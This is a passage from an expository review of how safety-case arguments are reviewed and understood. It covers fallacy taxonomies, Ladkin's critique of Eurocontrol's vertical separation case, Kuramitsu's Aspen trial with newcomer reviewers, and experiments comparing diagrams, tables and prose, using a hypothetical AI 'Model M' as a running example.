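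They first tried sorting the fallacies by what was wrong with the argument, such as whether its premises were irrelevant or just too few. But a reader would have to diagnose the fault before they could look it up. They settled on eight categories based mostly on the type of argument, so that a reader faced with statistics can go straight to the mathematical fallacies. The examples below come from the three cases, a sample entry in the group's own list, Yuan and colleagues, or the imaginary Model M.

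| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The conclusion turns up in its own support | The system is safe because its process meets the standard, and the process meets the standard because the system is safe |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts from a weak claim | Training specifications offered as evidence that the training is valid |
| Fallacious appeals | The support is an authority or comparison with no bearing on the claim | Model M is safe to release because rival companies release similar models |
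| Mathematical fallacies | The author draws too much from the numbers | Ten trials of Model M's filter yield a failure rate with four decimal places |
| Unsupported assertions | Nothing backs the claim | The author cites a lack of evidence for other hazards but no search for any |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some circumstances and the author assumes the rest | Model M's service blocks weapons requests in English, so it blocks them in every language |
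| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs | Each region's airspace is safe, so the whole is safe, with nothing about hand-overs |
| Linguistic fallacies | Words are vague or change their meaning | The author shows that a system is reliable and concludes that it is safe |

The last example matters more than it may seem to, because a pump that delivers the wrong dose every time is perfectly reliable.

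The group left tricks meant to deceive off its list because it assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception. The Nimrod handover gives reason to doubt that assumption, since Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems had deliberately hidden how much work was unfinished. The group also dropped two fallacies, "hasty inductive generalization" (too little evidence for the claim) and "drawing the wrong conclusion", although Reviewer A had flagged seven instances of them in the vertical separation case. The group thought the first was so broad that it covered most of the others. A reviewer who used only the finished list would have to classify some of A's findings as other fallacies.

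Yuan and colleagues propose automating some of this work, since manual reviews are expensive and depend on the reviewer's skill. They would translate the text of each GSN box into formal logic and search for known patterns. For the hand-over problem, the program would look for an argument that the whole is safe because its parts are, then check for a statement about how the parts interact. Unlike Reviewer A, it would flag every repeat of a flaw. But an author could pass this check by adding a box that says the parts do not interact, even if they do, so a person would still have to judge the new box.

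### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a pond can catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the pond probably holds many more fish than anyone has caught. With *n*₁ fish in the first batch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimate for the whole pond is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

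The same capture-recapture method can estimate the number of flaws in a document from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. For the vertical separation case, it gives 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68 fallacies. The reviewers together found 29, which would leave about 39 that neither noticed.

This number is only an illustration, and Reviewer A's decision to stop flagging the repeated inference is enough to make it unreliable. The estimate changes with how that inference is counted, even though the text and both reviewers' opinions of it stay the same. If A had kept flagging it to the end, A's count would have been 26 and the overlap 15, and the estimate would have fallen to 26 × 18 / 15, or about 31, leaving almost nothing to find. If the repeated inference counts once, the estimate is 12 × 4 / 1, or 48 different flaws against 15 found, and it depends entirely on a single shared item.

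The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the reviewers search independently. Some flaws are surely more obvious than others, so both reviewers tend to catch the same easy ones, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Reviewers who look for different kinds of flaw lower the overlap and push the estimate up. Some complaints may also not be real flaws, and no independent list of true flaws exists for any of these documents to check them against. The two reviewers later decided that one of A's three complaints about the Swiss case was mistaken, and they may have agreed on other mistakes without realising it. The formula gives no estimate for the Swiss case because the overlap is zero.

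The raw counts still support the more modest conclusion that B's report of no flaws in the Swiss case was weak evidence that it had none. A read the same 22 pages and found two flaws that B later accepted.

### A third reader of the vertical separation case

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, criticised the same case on different grounds. Aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system that can tell a pilot to climb or descend at once. With only 1,000 feet between layers of traffic, that manoeuvre might create a conflict with a third aircraft. Ladkin writes in *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* that Eurocontrol considered only pairs of aircraft in its hazard assessment and had not worked out the combined risk over the different situations.

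Three Eurocontrol managers met Ladkin in Brussels and told him he had misunderstood the argument. They said a separate research project had done that calculation, and they gave him its reports. In them Ladkin found a simulation based on a couple of days of radar data, but he did not find the calculation.

He also thought that Eurocontrol had far too little data. Its target was about one collision in every 200 to 400 million flight hours. Europe had 8 million flights a year and expected 10 million. At roughly two hours each, that is up to 20 million flight hours a year, so confirming the target from the collision record alone would take some 10 to 20 years. Eurocontrol denied the criticism, according to AVweb's *RVSM May Not Be Safe*, and argued that modern aircraft hold their height precisely enough for the smaller gap. That is a fair reply about the shortage of collision data, since engineers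 can measure height-keeping much faster than they can count collisions. It is less relevant to what happens when a pilot has to leave the assigned height in response to an alarm.

Reviewers with only nine pages of diagrams could not have made Ladkin's objection in full, because it depended on technical reports outside the safety case and on knowing how collision-avoidance systems behave. None of this shows that the smaller separation was dangerous. Eurocontrol kept monitoring safety after the launch, and *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* aims to show that operations still met the criteria in the original case, though Eurocontrol was assessing its own work.

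### The prose case that impressed both reviewers

Both reviewers found the Opalinus Clay case, the only one written in prose, the most compelling of the three. It is presumably the clear prose case that Holloway, one of the study's authors, recalled in 2008. A sceptic about diagrams could point out that 22 pages of prose contained 2 fallacies, while 11 pages of diagrams contained 43.

We can learn almost nothing about the formats from these figures. The cases had different authors and subjects, and a case about a layer of clay doesn't have to cover crew training. The two air traffic cases were preliminary. The reviewers also read the diagrams without the surrounding prose, which may have contained some of the missing explanations. Nagra's case may have impressed the reviewers because it offered several separate lines of argument, including a comparison between releases from the store and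 natural radioactivity in the environment.

The diagrams may even have worked as intended. If they make bad reasoning easier to see, they should produce more complaints than equally bad prose. The Swiss case did have weak points. Nagra described how a panel of experts chose which uncertainties to study but did not mention which suggestions the panel had rejected, or why. It also assumed that anyone who disturbs the waste in the distant future will have today's technology or something moderately better, though the reviewers admitted that this assumption would be hard to avoid. Only comparing the same argument in both formats could settle whether the diagrams helped.

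### A procedure for reviewing in stages

The reviewers in the study read through the text and noted whatever struck them. The GSN standard from SCSC recommends a more orderly review, with four steps and then an audit of the evidence. Kelly published an earlier version of this method in 2007, the year after the fallacy study. A reviewer who finds a serious problem at one step should usually stop there, because it will cause confusion in later steps. For example, an argument may look weak only because its author explained it badly.

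In the argument comprehension step, the reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. SCSC says this should take little effort with a GSN diagram, but that reviewers of other cases too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument. This step would not expose many fallacies. But with it, the reviewers might have noticed early on that the vertical separation case repeatedly used one pattern, and they could then have agreed to record it once and list where it appeared.

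**Well-formedness checks.** The reviewer looks for circular arguments, unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role and disconnected fragments. Software can do some of this. This check should catch another weak point in the Swiss case, where Nagra said it had treated uncertainties pessimistically but gave no evidence for this. The flight-crew training argument would pass, because every box has a clear place and the claim has four supports.

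Expressive sufficiency checks test whether the author has explained enough for a reader to follow the argument. Elsewhere in the standard, SCSC lists words that mean little without a definition, such as "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely". Two people working from that list would probably agree about vague language more often than Reviewers A and B did. But a list can't catch ambiguity that comes from grammar. SCSC counts at least five correct readings of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", and a reader who has settled on one may never notice the others.

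**Argument criticism and defeat.** The reviewer asks whether the premises are strong enough and looks for defeaters. Most of the important findings in the study belong to this step. The training specifications fail on relevance, and the whole-airspace arguments fail on coverage because they leave out the hand-overs. SCSC also asks about robustness, meaning how much a small change in the evidence would weaken the conclusion. A system that beats its target by a wide margin is usually more convincing than one that barely meets it. But the narrow margin may justify more confidence if it rests on pessimistic assumptions and the wide margin rests on optimistic ones.

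To audit the evidence, a reviewer checks that each item exists and supports the claim that cites it. For the Nimrod, that would have meant opening the hazard log. Ladkin did this kind of check when he searched Eurocontrol's reports for the missing calculation. The two reviewers in the study did not audit anything because they were concerned only with form.

The last two steps catch the most serious problems but also need the most knowledge of the field. A company director could do much of the second and third steps in an afternoon with a checklist. But it takes someone who knows about collision alarms to notice that one might send an aircraft into the path of another. SCSC says much the same about finding counter-evidence, which depends on knowing what the author has left out.

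SCSC supports the procedure with reasons and examples but reports no test of whether people who use it find more flaws or agree more often. Greenwell and colleagues planned a trial of their own list. Students and professional engineers would read a set of safety arguments and mark the fallacious ones. Some participants would have the list and others would not, and the researchers would score their answers. The same design would work for the staged procedure.

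## Newcomers reading safety diagrams in the Aspen project

Greenwell's two reviewers already knew how to analyze an argument, but Kimio Kuramitsu, a computer scientist at Yokohama National University, asked whether people who had never seen an assurance case could learn to read one and then catch each other's mistakes. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* (Kuramitsu, 2016) describes a two-year trial on Aspen, a website where students write and submit programming exercises. Four people argued about the site's dependability in a single GSN diagram. The newcomers among them learned to read the notation with about an hour's teaching, but nobody challenged an untested claim about the servers, and the servers later went down during a class.

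The diagram was an argument that Aspen, which was not a safety-critical system, would stay available, run without faults, keep students' work and protect their personal data. No regulator checks such claims about ordinary web services. Kuramitsu hoped that people who would suffer from each other's false claims would check them instead.

### Four people and one diagram

| Role | Person | Part in the argument |
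|---|---|---|
| Owner | Kuramitsu | Set the top claim and its assumptions, and mediated disputes |
| Developer | A programmer at a software firm | Argued that the software was dependable |
| Operator | A systems engineer at another firm, with over ten years' experience of running web services | Argued that the running service was dependable |
| User | A teacher from another institution who used Aspen in her classroom | Reviewed the developer's and operator's claims |

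The developer and operator also reviewed each other's claims, and the owner reviewed both.

The participants were new to assurance cases and doubted their usefulness. Kuramitsu lectured them for about an hour on the GSN symbols, without covering the theory of assurance cases, and gave them a web-based viewer for the diagram and some ready-made argument patterns. In an earlier version of the paper, *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, Kuramitsu (2015) reports that "No one had difficulty" reading the diagrams.

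This is encouraging, but Kuramitsu relied on his own observations and did not score anyone's comprehension. Two of his three newcomers were software professionals, and the third presumably taught programming, so none of them was much like a non-executive director. They also watched the diagram grow from almost nothing, which is easier than making sense of a finished one.

Each element of the diagram carried the name of the person who wrote it. Participants could also attach signed rebuttals, which here meant any challenge to a claim or its evidence. GSN had no symbol for rebuttals, so the project used a context box linked to the evidence. Kuramitsu called rebuttals "risks" when talking to the participants, to make it easier for them to object. If participants disagreed, everyone met in one place to settle it.

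Anyone who did not object to a claim was taken to have approved it, and shared responsibility if it led to a failure. Kuramitsu concedes that this penalty seemed unrealistic, but says it made people look for faults. It was aimed at a real problem, since each party at the Nimrod handover could leave the checking to somebody else.

### Where they objected

The diagram grew from 4 elements to 134 over 40 revisions. This growth shows that people kept working on the diagram, but not how well they understood it. Kuramitsu interprets the growth partly as a sign of how much was missing from the argument when development ended.

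The operator made nine rebuttals to the developer's claims before the service started. One of those claims was that Aspen would never lose the programs students submitted. The developer's evidence was that Aspen stored them in a Git repository, which keeps successive versions of files. The operator pointed out that a disk could fail and that there were no backups. There was no time to change the storage design, so the operator agreed to make regular backups once the service was running.

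This was a good objection because the developer's evidence, though true, did not support the claim. The operator noticed this even though he had only just learned the notation. He often asked for more evidence than the developer could easily supply, and Kuramitsu had to mediate. The developer had mostly cited other people's experience reports from the internet, and his ordinary software tests did not address the claims in the diagram.

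The operator's own claims drew fewer challenges than the developer's. Kuramitsu counted ten revisions to the development claims and two to the operation claims. These figures match the gaps between version numbers (12 to 22 for development, 27 to 29 for operation), so they are a rough measure, since one new version could contain several objections or only a minor edit. The developer may also have made more claims. But the objections themselves follow the same pattern. The teacher asked the operator for a help desk in case of trouble, and neither she nor Kuramitsu challenged his claims in any other way.

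### The class that brought down the servers

The operator had claimed that the servers could "scale out", meaning that adding servers would let the system handle more traffic. He had never tested this under any traffic, and nobody objected. Then a class used Aspen together and the server went down.

The operator first suspected an unknown bug in Aspen. The developer found some bugs that seemed relevant, which misled them both. Three weeks later the operator discovered that traffic had risen too fast for the servers to scale out.

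There was also a mistake at the top of the diagram. The argument assumed that 100 students would submit work from home, with at most five connected at once. The class had about 40 students, which was well under 100 but eight times the assumed load. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

average number connected = students × time each spends connected / period over which they are spread.

Suppose 100 students each spend one hour on Aspen at some point in a 20-hour period (invented figures). On average, 100 × 1 / 20 = 5 are connected at once. If 40 students all log on for the same one-hour lesson, 40 × 1 / 1 = 40 are connected. Anyone who checked only the total number of students would have thought the class was well within the limit.

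The 2015 version reproduces part of the operator's argument about heavy traffic. One box gives the assumption of five simultaneous users, and a rebuttal beside it reads "Exceeding the assumption". The rebuttal may date from after the failure, since nobody had challenged the operator's claim about scaling. The evidence in this part of the diagram is that the operator had installed a monitoring tool. This supports the claim directly above it, that he could detect excess traffic, but doesn't show that the servers could cope with it.

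After the failure, the operator asked the teacher to stop her students from all logging on at once. She told him to add servers, as he had claimed in the diagram that he could, and the class eventually got extra capacity. So she understood the claim well enough to hold him to it, though she had been unable to judge beforehand whether it was true. Kuramitsu had expected the prospect of such demands to make operators more careful about what they claimed, but he found that the burden of collecting evidence outweighed that incentive.

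### Whether the diagram helped afterwards

Kuramitsu concludes that the diagram was useful because it made problems easier to trace after the failure. When the participants went back to it, they could see that the scaling claim was overconfident. They later found the faulty assumption under the top claim and had to recheck all the evidence. Having the assumption written down in one place probably helped with that. In the second year the project adopted Moodle, an open-source teaching platform, and moved to Amazon's cloud servers. Kuramitsu says that newcomers could follow the reasons for these changes more easily than they could have from unstructured emails.

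But no comparison group worked from emails, so this is the judgement of someone who designed the method, owned the system and took part in the argument. Even with the diagram, the operator and developer spent three weeks on the wrong explanation. Kuramitsu was also less positive in 2015 about the second-year changes. He wrote that the participants could not derive them as reasonable conclusions from the argument that the system needed to evolve, and that they had found this part hard to structure without a ready-made pattern. He also warned against drawing a definitive conclusion from one case.

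### Why nobody objected

Kuramitsu attributes the silence to a lack of expertise. The teacher did not know how to run servers, so she trusted someone who did, which is often reasonable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the developer and Kuramitsu were also supposed to review the operator's claims. The developer wrote software for a living and Kuramitsu led a research group on software assurance, so both presumably knew what a load test was.

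Self-interest may explain some of the difference. The operator had to run whatever the developer delivered, so he had a strong reason to find its faults. The developer had less to lose from a badly run service, despite the rule about shared responsibility. One system and four people are too few to tell how much of the silence came from ignorance and how much from having little at stake.

The teacher also knew that a class starts an exercise together, which the operator may not have known. This was relevant because the assumption of five simultaneous users was about how students behave. She may not have connected a technical phrase about simultaneous access with her own lesson, or she may have supposed that the engineers had allowed for it. If someone had asked her how many students would be using Aspen at the same moment, she could probably have exposed the mistake. She could also have asked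 the operator whether he had ever tried the system with a full class, a question that requires no knowledge of servers.

In another pilot, professional software developers reviewed code that scientists had written for published research. According to *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), they could work out what the code did and whether it did so efficiently, but none felt able to judge whether it implemented the science properly. Few read the accompanying paper in detail, usually because they thought they lacked the background. These reviewers said what they could not judge, but under Aspen's rule, a teacher who could not assess a claim would have counted as approving it, just like an engineer who had checked it thoroughly. A third option, "I can't judge this", might have shown Kuramitsu that no qualified person had checked the scaling claim.

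It is less clear that ignorance makes reviewers lenient in general. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), a study of conference paper reviews, found that reviewers with little confidence in their judgement tended to be more lenient. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) cites a similar result from 1,044 reviewers of funding applications, in which those who rated their own expertise highly were harsher. But its own sample, about a sixth of that size, showed at most a marginal trend.

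*Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) reports the opposite pattern among reviewers of proposals for the ALMA telescope in Chile. Those who claimed little or no knowledge of a proposal tended to rank it lower. Oddly, the effect seemed to come mainly from reviewers whose declared expertise did match the proposal. The difference from Aspen may arise because a reviewer can give a low rank to a proposal they merely find unconvincing, whereas the Aspen teacher would have had to put a specific objection in writing, under her own name, to an engineer who knew far more about the subject.

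Studying assurance cases does not seem to make up for a lack of subject knowledge. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside team spent a week going over methods for structuring such arguments before each member read the safety case. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance still clearly tended to spot concerns more readily.

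### People who know the subject but not the method

Writing an assurance case is harder than reading one. Kobayashi, Tanaka and colleagues (2017) tested beginners after training and report in *Challenges of Assurance Case Description Method in Japan* that organisations find it difficult to teach staff to write appropriate cases. In *Facilitating Use of Assurance Cases in Industries by Workshops*, Matsuno, Takai and Yamamoto (2020) draw on a decade of teaching the subject in Japan. They think their workshops have improved and have helped people use assurance cases, but still see "essential difficulties" in creating one. An hour's lesson was enough at Aspen partly because Kuramitsu supplied the patterns.

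A larger British study, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), examined hospital staff who knew their subject well but had never written a safety case. It drew on 143 interviews across a programme at nine hospital sites and on 13 safety cases that clinical teams had written for their executives and boards. The teams found the writing difficult, even though in the first phase they had in-person training, a reference manual and telephone support, far more help than anyone had at Aspen.

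The teams were much better at describing hazards than at arguing that they had made anything safe. One team found 99 ways its part of the hospital's work could fail. But none of the 13 cases contained an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument, and some teams just listed what their project had done. Inexperience was probably only part of the reason. Many of the hazards came from problems the teams could not fix, such as staffing levels, so a confident claim of safety would often have been false.

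Liberati and colleagues also interviewed senior leaders, the intended readers. One thought a safety case would be easier to respond to than the safety data they usually received. Another could not see how it differed from the hospital's existing risk register, and a third expected that nobody would read safety cases if staff wrote hundreds of them. Even leaders who saw the value of a safety case could not always act on it, because some problems needed money or cooperation from other organisations. Some feared that a safety case for one area would draw money away from worse problems that nobody had written up.

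## Experiments comparing diagrams, tables and prose

Opinions about safety cases, like those of the hospital leaders, are much easier to find than tests of them. Habli and colleagues, the York engineers, looked for research on whether safety cases do any good and found very little. An earlier review by Rinehart and colleagues had collected seven claims in favour of assurance cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods do. But Rinehart and colleagues relied on publications that contained little systematic testing and on practitioners' accounts of their own work.

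Mallory Graydon of NASA tried to make such claims testable. Habli and colleagues quote one general form from Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*: some form of argument gives a stated person more or better value of a stated kind than an alternative does. For the imaginary Model M, one such hypothesis might be that the GSN diagram helps company directors find more planted flaws than the same argument in prose. The form is useful because researchers must name the reader, the benefit and the comparison to use it, and advocates of GSN usually leave out at least one of these.

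Habli and colleagues like the hypotheses but think they don't fit together, and that they leave out the type of system and its setting. They want theories of how a safety case changes what people do, including some unflattering to safety cases, so that experiments can choose between rivals. For example, one theory might be that diagrams help readers see an argument's structure, and a rival might be that diagrams only make readers more confident. Both would explain why people praise diagrams, but only the first predicts that readers will find more flaws. Habli and colleagues also point out that no company would pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers could compare the results. That is a serious obstacle to testing whether safety cases prevent accidents, but it matters much less for testing comprehension, which requires only one argument in two formats and some volunteers.

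Even so, a limited search in late 2026 found no controlled experiment that compared readers of a GSN or CAE safety case with readers of the same case in another format. Hobbs's experiment in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) examined whether safety case notation influences the structure of the argument, not whether readers understand it. Some recent research studies software rather than human readers, including *LLMs as Judges* (2025), on the automatic review of GSN cases, and *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026). The nearest evidence about human readers comes from other kinds of documents.

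### Cognitive fit

In 1991 the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed the theory of cognitive fit to explain why experiments comparing graphs and tables had conflicting results. According to the theory, a format helps when it presents information in the form the task requires. Otherwise the reader has to convert the information, which takes time and causes mistakes. For example, a railway timetable is better for finding out when the 9:15 arrives, and a route map is better for working out which towns lose their trains if a bridge closes. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) applies the theory to documents about risk, suggesting that tables should suit simple look-up questions and diagrams might suit questions about how things connect.

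In the Model M example, readers find a fact when they report how many weapons requests the service blocked, trace a dependency when they work out which claims lose their support if the security firm withdraws its report, and spot a flaw when they notice that 50 test tasks may be a poor guide to real break-ins. Cognitive fit predicts that a table will help most with finding the fact and a diagram with tracing the dependency. It is less useful for predicting which format will help readers spot the flaw, because no format shows the missing step.

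### Security risks as tables and diagrams

The most thorough experiments are by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, in *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*. They gave computing students in Italy and Brazil an assessment of the security risks to a health-care network. Some got a table that followed a US government standard, and others got a diagram in CORAS, a notation with icons for elements such as threats, vulnerabilities and safeguards. After a ten-minute introduction, the students had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions. In a second study, each student used both formats, one for the health-care network and the other for an online bank.

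Readers answered each question by listing items from the assessment, and the researchers scored each list for precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the reader listed. If a question has four correct items and a reader lists three items, two of which are correct, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4.

The later experiment involved 61 professionals with an average of nine years' work experience. It added a third format, a version of the CORAS diagram that used plain boxes with labels such as "threat" instead of icons.

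| Readers | Format | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students, one format each | Table | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| | Icon diagram | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 83 students, both formats | Table | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| | Icon diagram | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 61 professionals, one format each | Table | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | Labelled diagram | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | Icon diagram | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Readers of the table did better every time, and the gap was widest for recall. Professionals who used the icon diagram missed 38% of the correct items, while those who used the table missed 8%. For someone checking a list of dangers, missing an item is usually worse than adding a wrong one.

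A table ought to win when the question is which consequences an attack could have for one asset. But some questions were harder. One asked for the mildest consequence among the incidents that a hacker could cause and that a particular safeguard would reduce, so the reader had to follow two relationships and then compare the results. If diagrams are good for tracing connections, they should have caught up here, and they barely did. The researchers combined precision *P* and recall *R* into a single score,

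*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

In the first student study, the table's lead on this score was 0.14 for simple questions and 0.09 for complex ones. In the second it was 0.17 and 0.16, and among the professionals it was 0.28 for both.

To explain this, Labunets and colleagues extend the theory, arguing that a table can also capture some chains of connections. Each row of their table described one attack, from threat to consequence, so a reader could trace it by reading across. The diagram showed shared elements only once, which saved space, but readers had to work out which lines belonged to the same attack.

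This explanation also suggests that the result might not apply to safety cases, because their claims depend on each other, while a row in a risk table makes sense by itself. A table of Model M's three sub-claims would show at a glance that a report supports each one, but not whether the top claim needs all three, unless someone added a sentence saying so.

The experiment with professionals also had a mistake in five of its 12 questions, which showed the diagram groups terms that belonged to the table. Labunets and colleagues discarded those questions for everybody, but confusion may have carried over to the other seven, and the diagram groups did rate the questions as less clear. Some of the table's 0.28 lead may therefore come from the mistake. The mistake can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the table also did better in both student studies. Electronic searching doesn't explain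 it either, since about 70% of readers used it with the table and about the same share with the icon diagram.

The labelled boxes seem to have helped, although the difference in recall between the two diagrams was inconclusive after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. GSN uses shapes to distinguish claims from evidence. Writing "claim" or "evidence" inside each shape would take almost no effort and, given these results, is worth trying for readers who have never seen the notation.

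### Safety standards and other technical documents

Safety standards are closer in subject to safety cases. They tell developers what they must do and what records to keep, often over hundreds of pages. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017) tested 16 undergraduates on excerpts from two standards, one for aircraft software and one for railway software. Each student read one excerpt as two pages of text and the other as a diagram of boxes and lines, and had to pick out 11 requirements in each.

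The students' average score was 17% higher with diagrams, but with so few people this could easily be chance. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up almost one time in ten (*p* = 0.096). In an earlier pilot by de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2016), students scored 24% less per minute with diagrams, possibly because of problems in the pilot's design.

The details fit Vessey's theory fairly well. None of the 16 students disagreed that the diagrams helped them understand relationships between concepts, but seven disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. The text seemed better for conveying when a requirement applies. De la Vara and colleagues suggest trying a mix of diagrams and tables.

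Other studies give equally mixed results. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, added notes about risk to diagrams of how a system's parts exchange messages. Readers understood written and graphical notes equally well, but spent 23% less time per task with the graphical ones. *On the Effect of Using SysML Requirement Diagrams to Comprehend Requirements* (2014) reports two experiments with 87 students in total, who understood a written specification significantly better when it came with diagrams. This is evidence for adding a diagram to the text, not for replacing the text with one.

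### Attack-defence trees

A reader of Model M's case has to know whether the top claim needs all of its sub-claims or just one. Readers of attack-defence trees, a notation for planning computer security, face the same question. In one example, a thief trying to steal the *Mona Lisa* can enter the Louvre by the door or by a window, but needs both a username and a password to switch off the alarm.

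Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, trained 25 people online, mostly computing students and researchers, and then 49 others in person, nearly all of them engineering students. Participants judged 24 true-or-false statements about abstract trees with letters in place of real events, then answered nine yes-or-no questions about realistic trees, such as one for a burglary, and made nine requested changes to trees. The average scores on these tasks were 78%, 91% and 61% online, and 81%, 92% and 75% in person. The researchers counted a score significantly above 60% as good understanding, a threshold based on Italian university grading. Only the online group's score for changing trees did not meet it.

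That threshold is too low for two of the three parts, because guessing alone will get half the true-or-false statements right on average. If a reader knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score *s* implies *k* = 2*s* − 1. On this rough correction, the online group knew about 57% of the answers about abstract trees (2 × 0.783 − 1) and 81% of those about realistic ones. Participants scored worst on changing a tree, which may be partly because that task leaves little room for guessing and partly because the online editor was clumsy, as some complained.

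Broccia and colleagues did not test a group that read the same information as text or a table, so their results provide no evidence that a tree diagram is better than a paragraph. The results are decent evidence that technically educated people can learn to read a tree diagram quickly, as the Aspen newcomers did.

### Judging arguments

Only a few of these experiments involved arguments. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested master's students in Belgrade who had no background in computing. All of them read short sets of arguments and rated each argument's strength from 1 to 4. Fifty-seven also saw a graph with arrows showing which arguments attacked which, and 41 had only the text.

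In one set of arguments, a railway company's website shows a train as on time and its app shows it as 20 minutes late. A third argument, that hackers have corrupted the company's information, undermines both. Researchers in formal argumentation have proposed principles for such cases, including that an argument nobody attacks should rank above any argument under attack. The students with graphs followed this principle 73% of the time, and those without graphs 47%. The graph group did better on all 44 items in the study, and the difference was statistically significant on 27.

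This large effect is the best evidence that a diagram can help non-engineers reason about an argument. But the researchers had drawn the arrows, so the graph group received part of the answer. An ordinary GSN diagram mostly shows support for its claims. A safety case would give its readers similar help only if its writers also drew in the weaknesses of their own argument, as they can when a template includes defeaters.

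Another of the principles is risky for a reviewer because it requires giving the top rating to any argument that nobody attacks. Students with graphs followed it 57% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. Vesic and colleagues suspect the principle is too strong, because readers may have their own reasons to doubt an argument. On the Aspen diagram, nobody attacked the claim that the servers could cope with heavy traffic, but the claim was false. A reviewer who followed the principle would score well in the Belgrade experiment but would wrongly approve the servers. A graph may therefore help readers use the objections on the page while making them less likely to think of others.

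In *Text vs. Graphs in Argument Analysis* (2021), Carneiro, Toniolo and colleagues had 20 people analyse political debates with a text editor and a graph editor. They report trade-offs between the two and don't conclude that either is better overall. The participants built their own analyses, which is closer to writing a safety case than to reading one.

### Alternatives to diagrams from NASA

People who dislike diagrams have other formats to choose from, although nobody seems to have tested them on readers either. Holloway's geometry-style version of a safety case has two columns, one for statements and one for the reason behind each. Part of Model M's case would look like this:

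| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Model M solved 4 of 50 tasks in a hacking test suite | Test report |
| 2. Trainee security analysts solved 15 of them | Test report |
| 3. Model M gives unskilled attackers no significant help in breaking into computer systems | 1, 2 |

The reason for line 3 has to list everything the conclusion depends on. In Holloway's example, a line giving the highest permitted accident rate comes between the calculated rate and the conclusion that the hazard is under control. Model M's version has no line connecting test tasks with real attackers. A reader might notice the missing line more easily here than in a diagram, where the connection is just an arrow, but that is a guess.

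One of Holloway's questions for anyone evaluating such formats is whether it is worse for an argument to leave readers unconvinced of something true or to convince them of something false. For a board about to release a dangerous product, being wrongly convinced is clearly worse, but an experimenter who counted only correct answers would not distinguish the two errors. Holloway also predicted that text would eventually become the main way to write and analyse safety cases, with diagrams in a supporting role. Text had not become dominant among the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Thirteen had used narrative text, but only two had used nothing else, while six had used only structured notations.

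Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, propose two more formats, a table and a "monograph". The monograph is a short paper in four parts. It states the main conclusion and any assumptions that apply throughout, lists the supporting conclusions like a table of contents, argues for each of them from the bottom up, and ends with a glossary. Model M's monograph would begin by arguing that the model is acceptably safe to release because of the three sub-claims, and by stating the developer's assumption that it has found every serious route to harm. A director who read only the first paragraph would at least see that assumption.

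The design draws on psychological research into how people learn from text. Heavner and Holloway recommend the monograph for readers who know little about the system, since studies have found that such readers do better with a fully explicit text. They want writers to state each assumption only once, because repetition can make a reader more confident than the evidence justifies. They also list the supporting conclusions in one order and argue for them in another, since some studies found that readers solve problems better when the outline and the text don't match.

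Heavner and Holloway's case for the table format is less convincing. They think it may suit readers who already know the field, because it can leave out steps between one conclusion and the next, and people learn more when they fill in the gaps themselves. This is reasonable for a textbook, whose author knows that the missing step is sound, but a step may be missing from a safety case because nobody has done the work. An expert who supplies it from memory has repaired the argument, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority forbids its own staff to do. Heavner and Holloway don't claim that either format is superior, and they warn that an argument should never convince an assessor that an unsafe system is safe. An experiment on their table should check whether experts fill gaps without realising it.

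### From students to boards

Most of the people in these experiments were students of computing or engineering, which matters less for some results than for others. In the first study by Labunets and colleagues, about two-thirds of the students rated themselves at least competent with modelling languages, which are mostly diagrams, but they did better with the table. Company directors have probably had less practice with such languages, so there is little reason to expect icons to suit them better. Labunets and colleagues also describe an experiment on business processes by Ottensooser and colleagues, in which everybody understood written descriptions well but only people with good knowledge of the notation understood the diagrams.

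The results on finding facts therefore probably apply to boards, though the size of the effect may differ. Boards need to find facts to answer some important questions, such as how many hazards were still open in the Nimrod safety case. Anyone approving it could have found that number in a minute from a table listing each hazard's status. The evidence on tracing dependencies is too mixed to choose a format for a board. Risk tables worked well for single chains, but diagrams may still be better for arguments with many branches, which these comparisons hardly tested.

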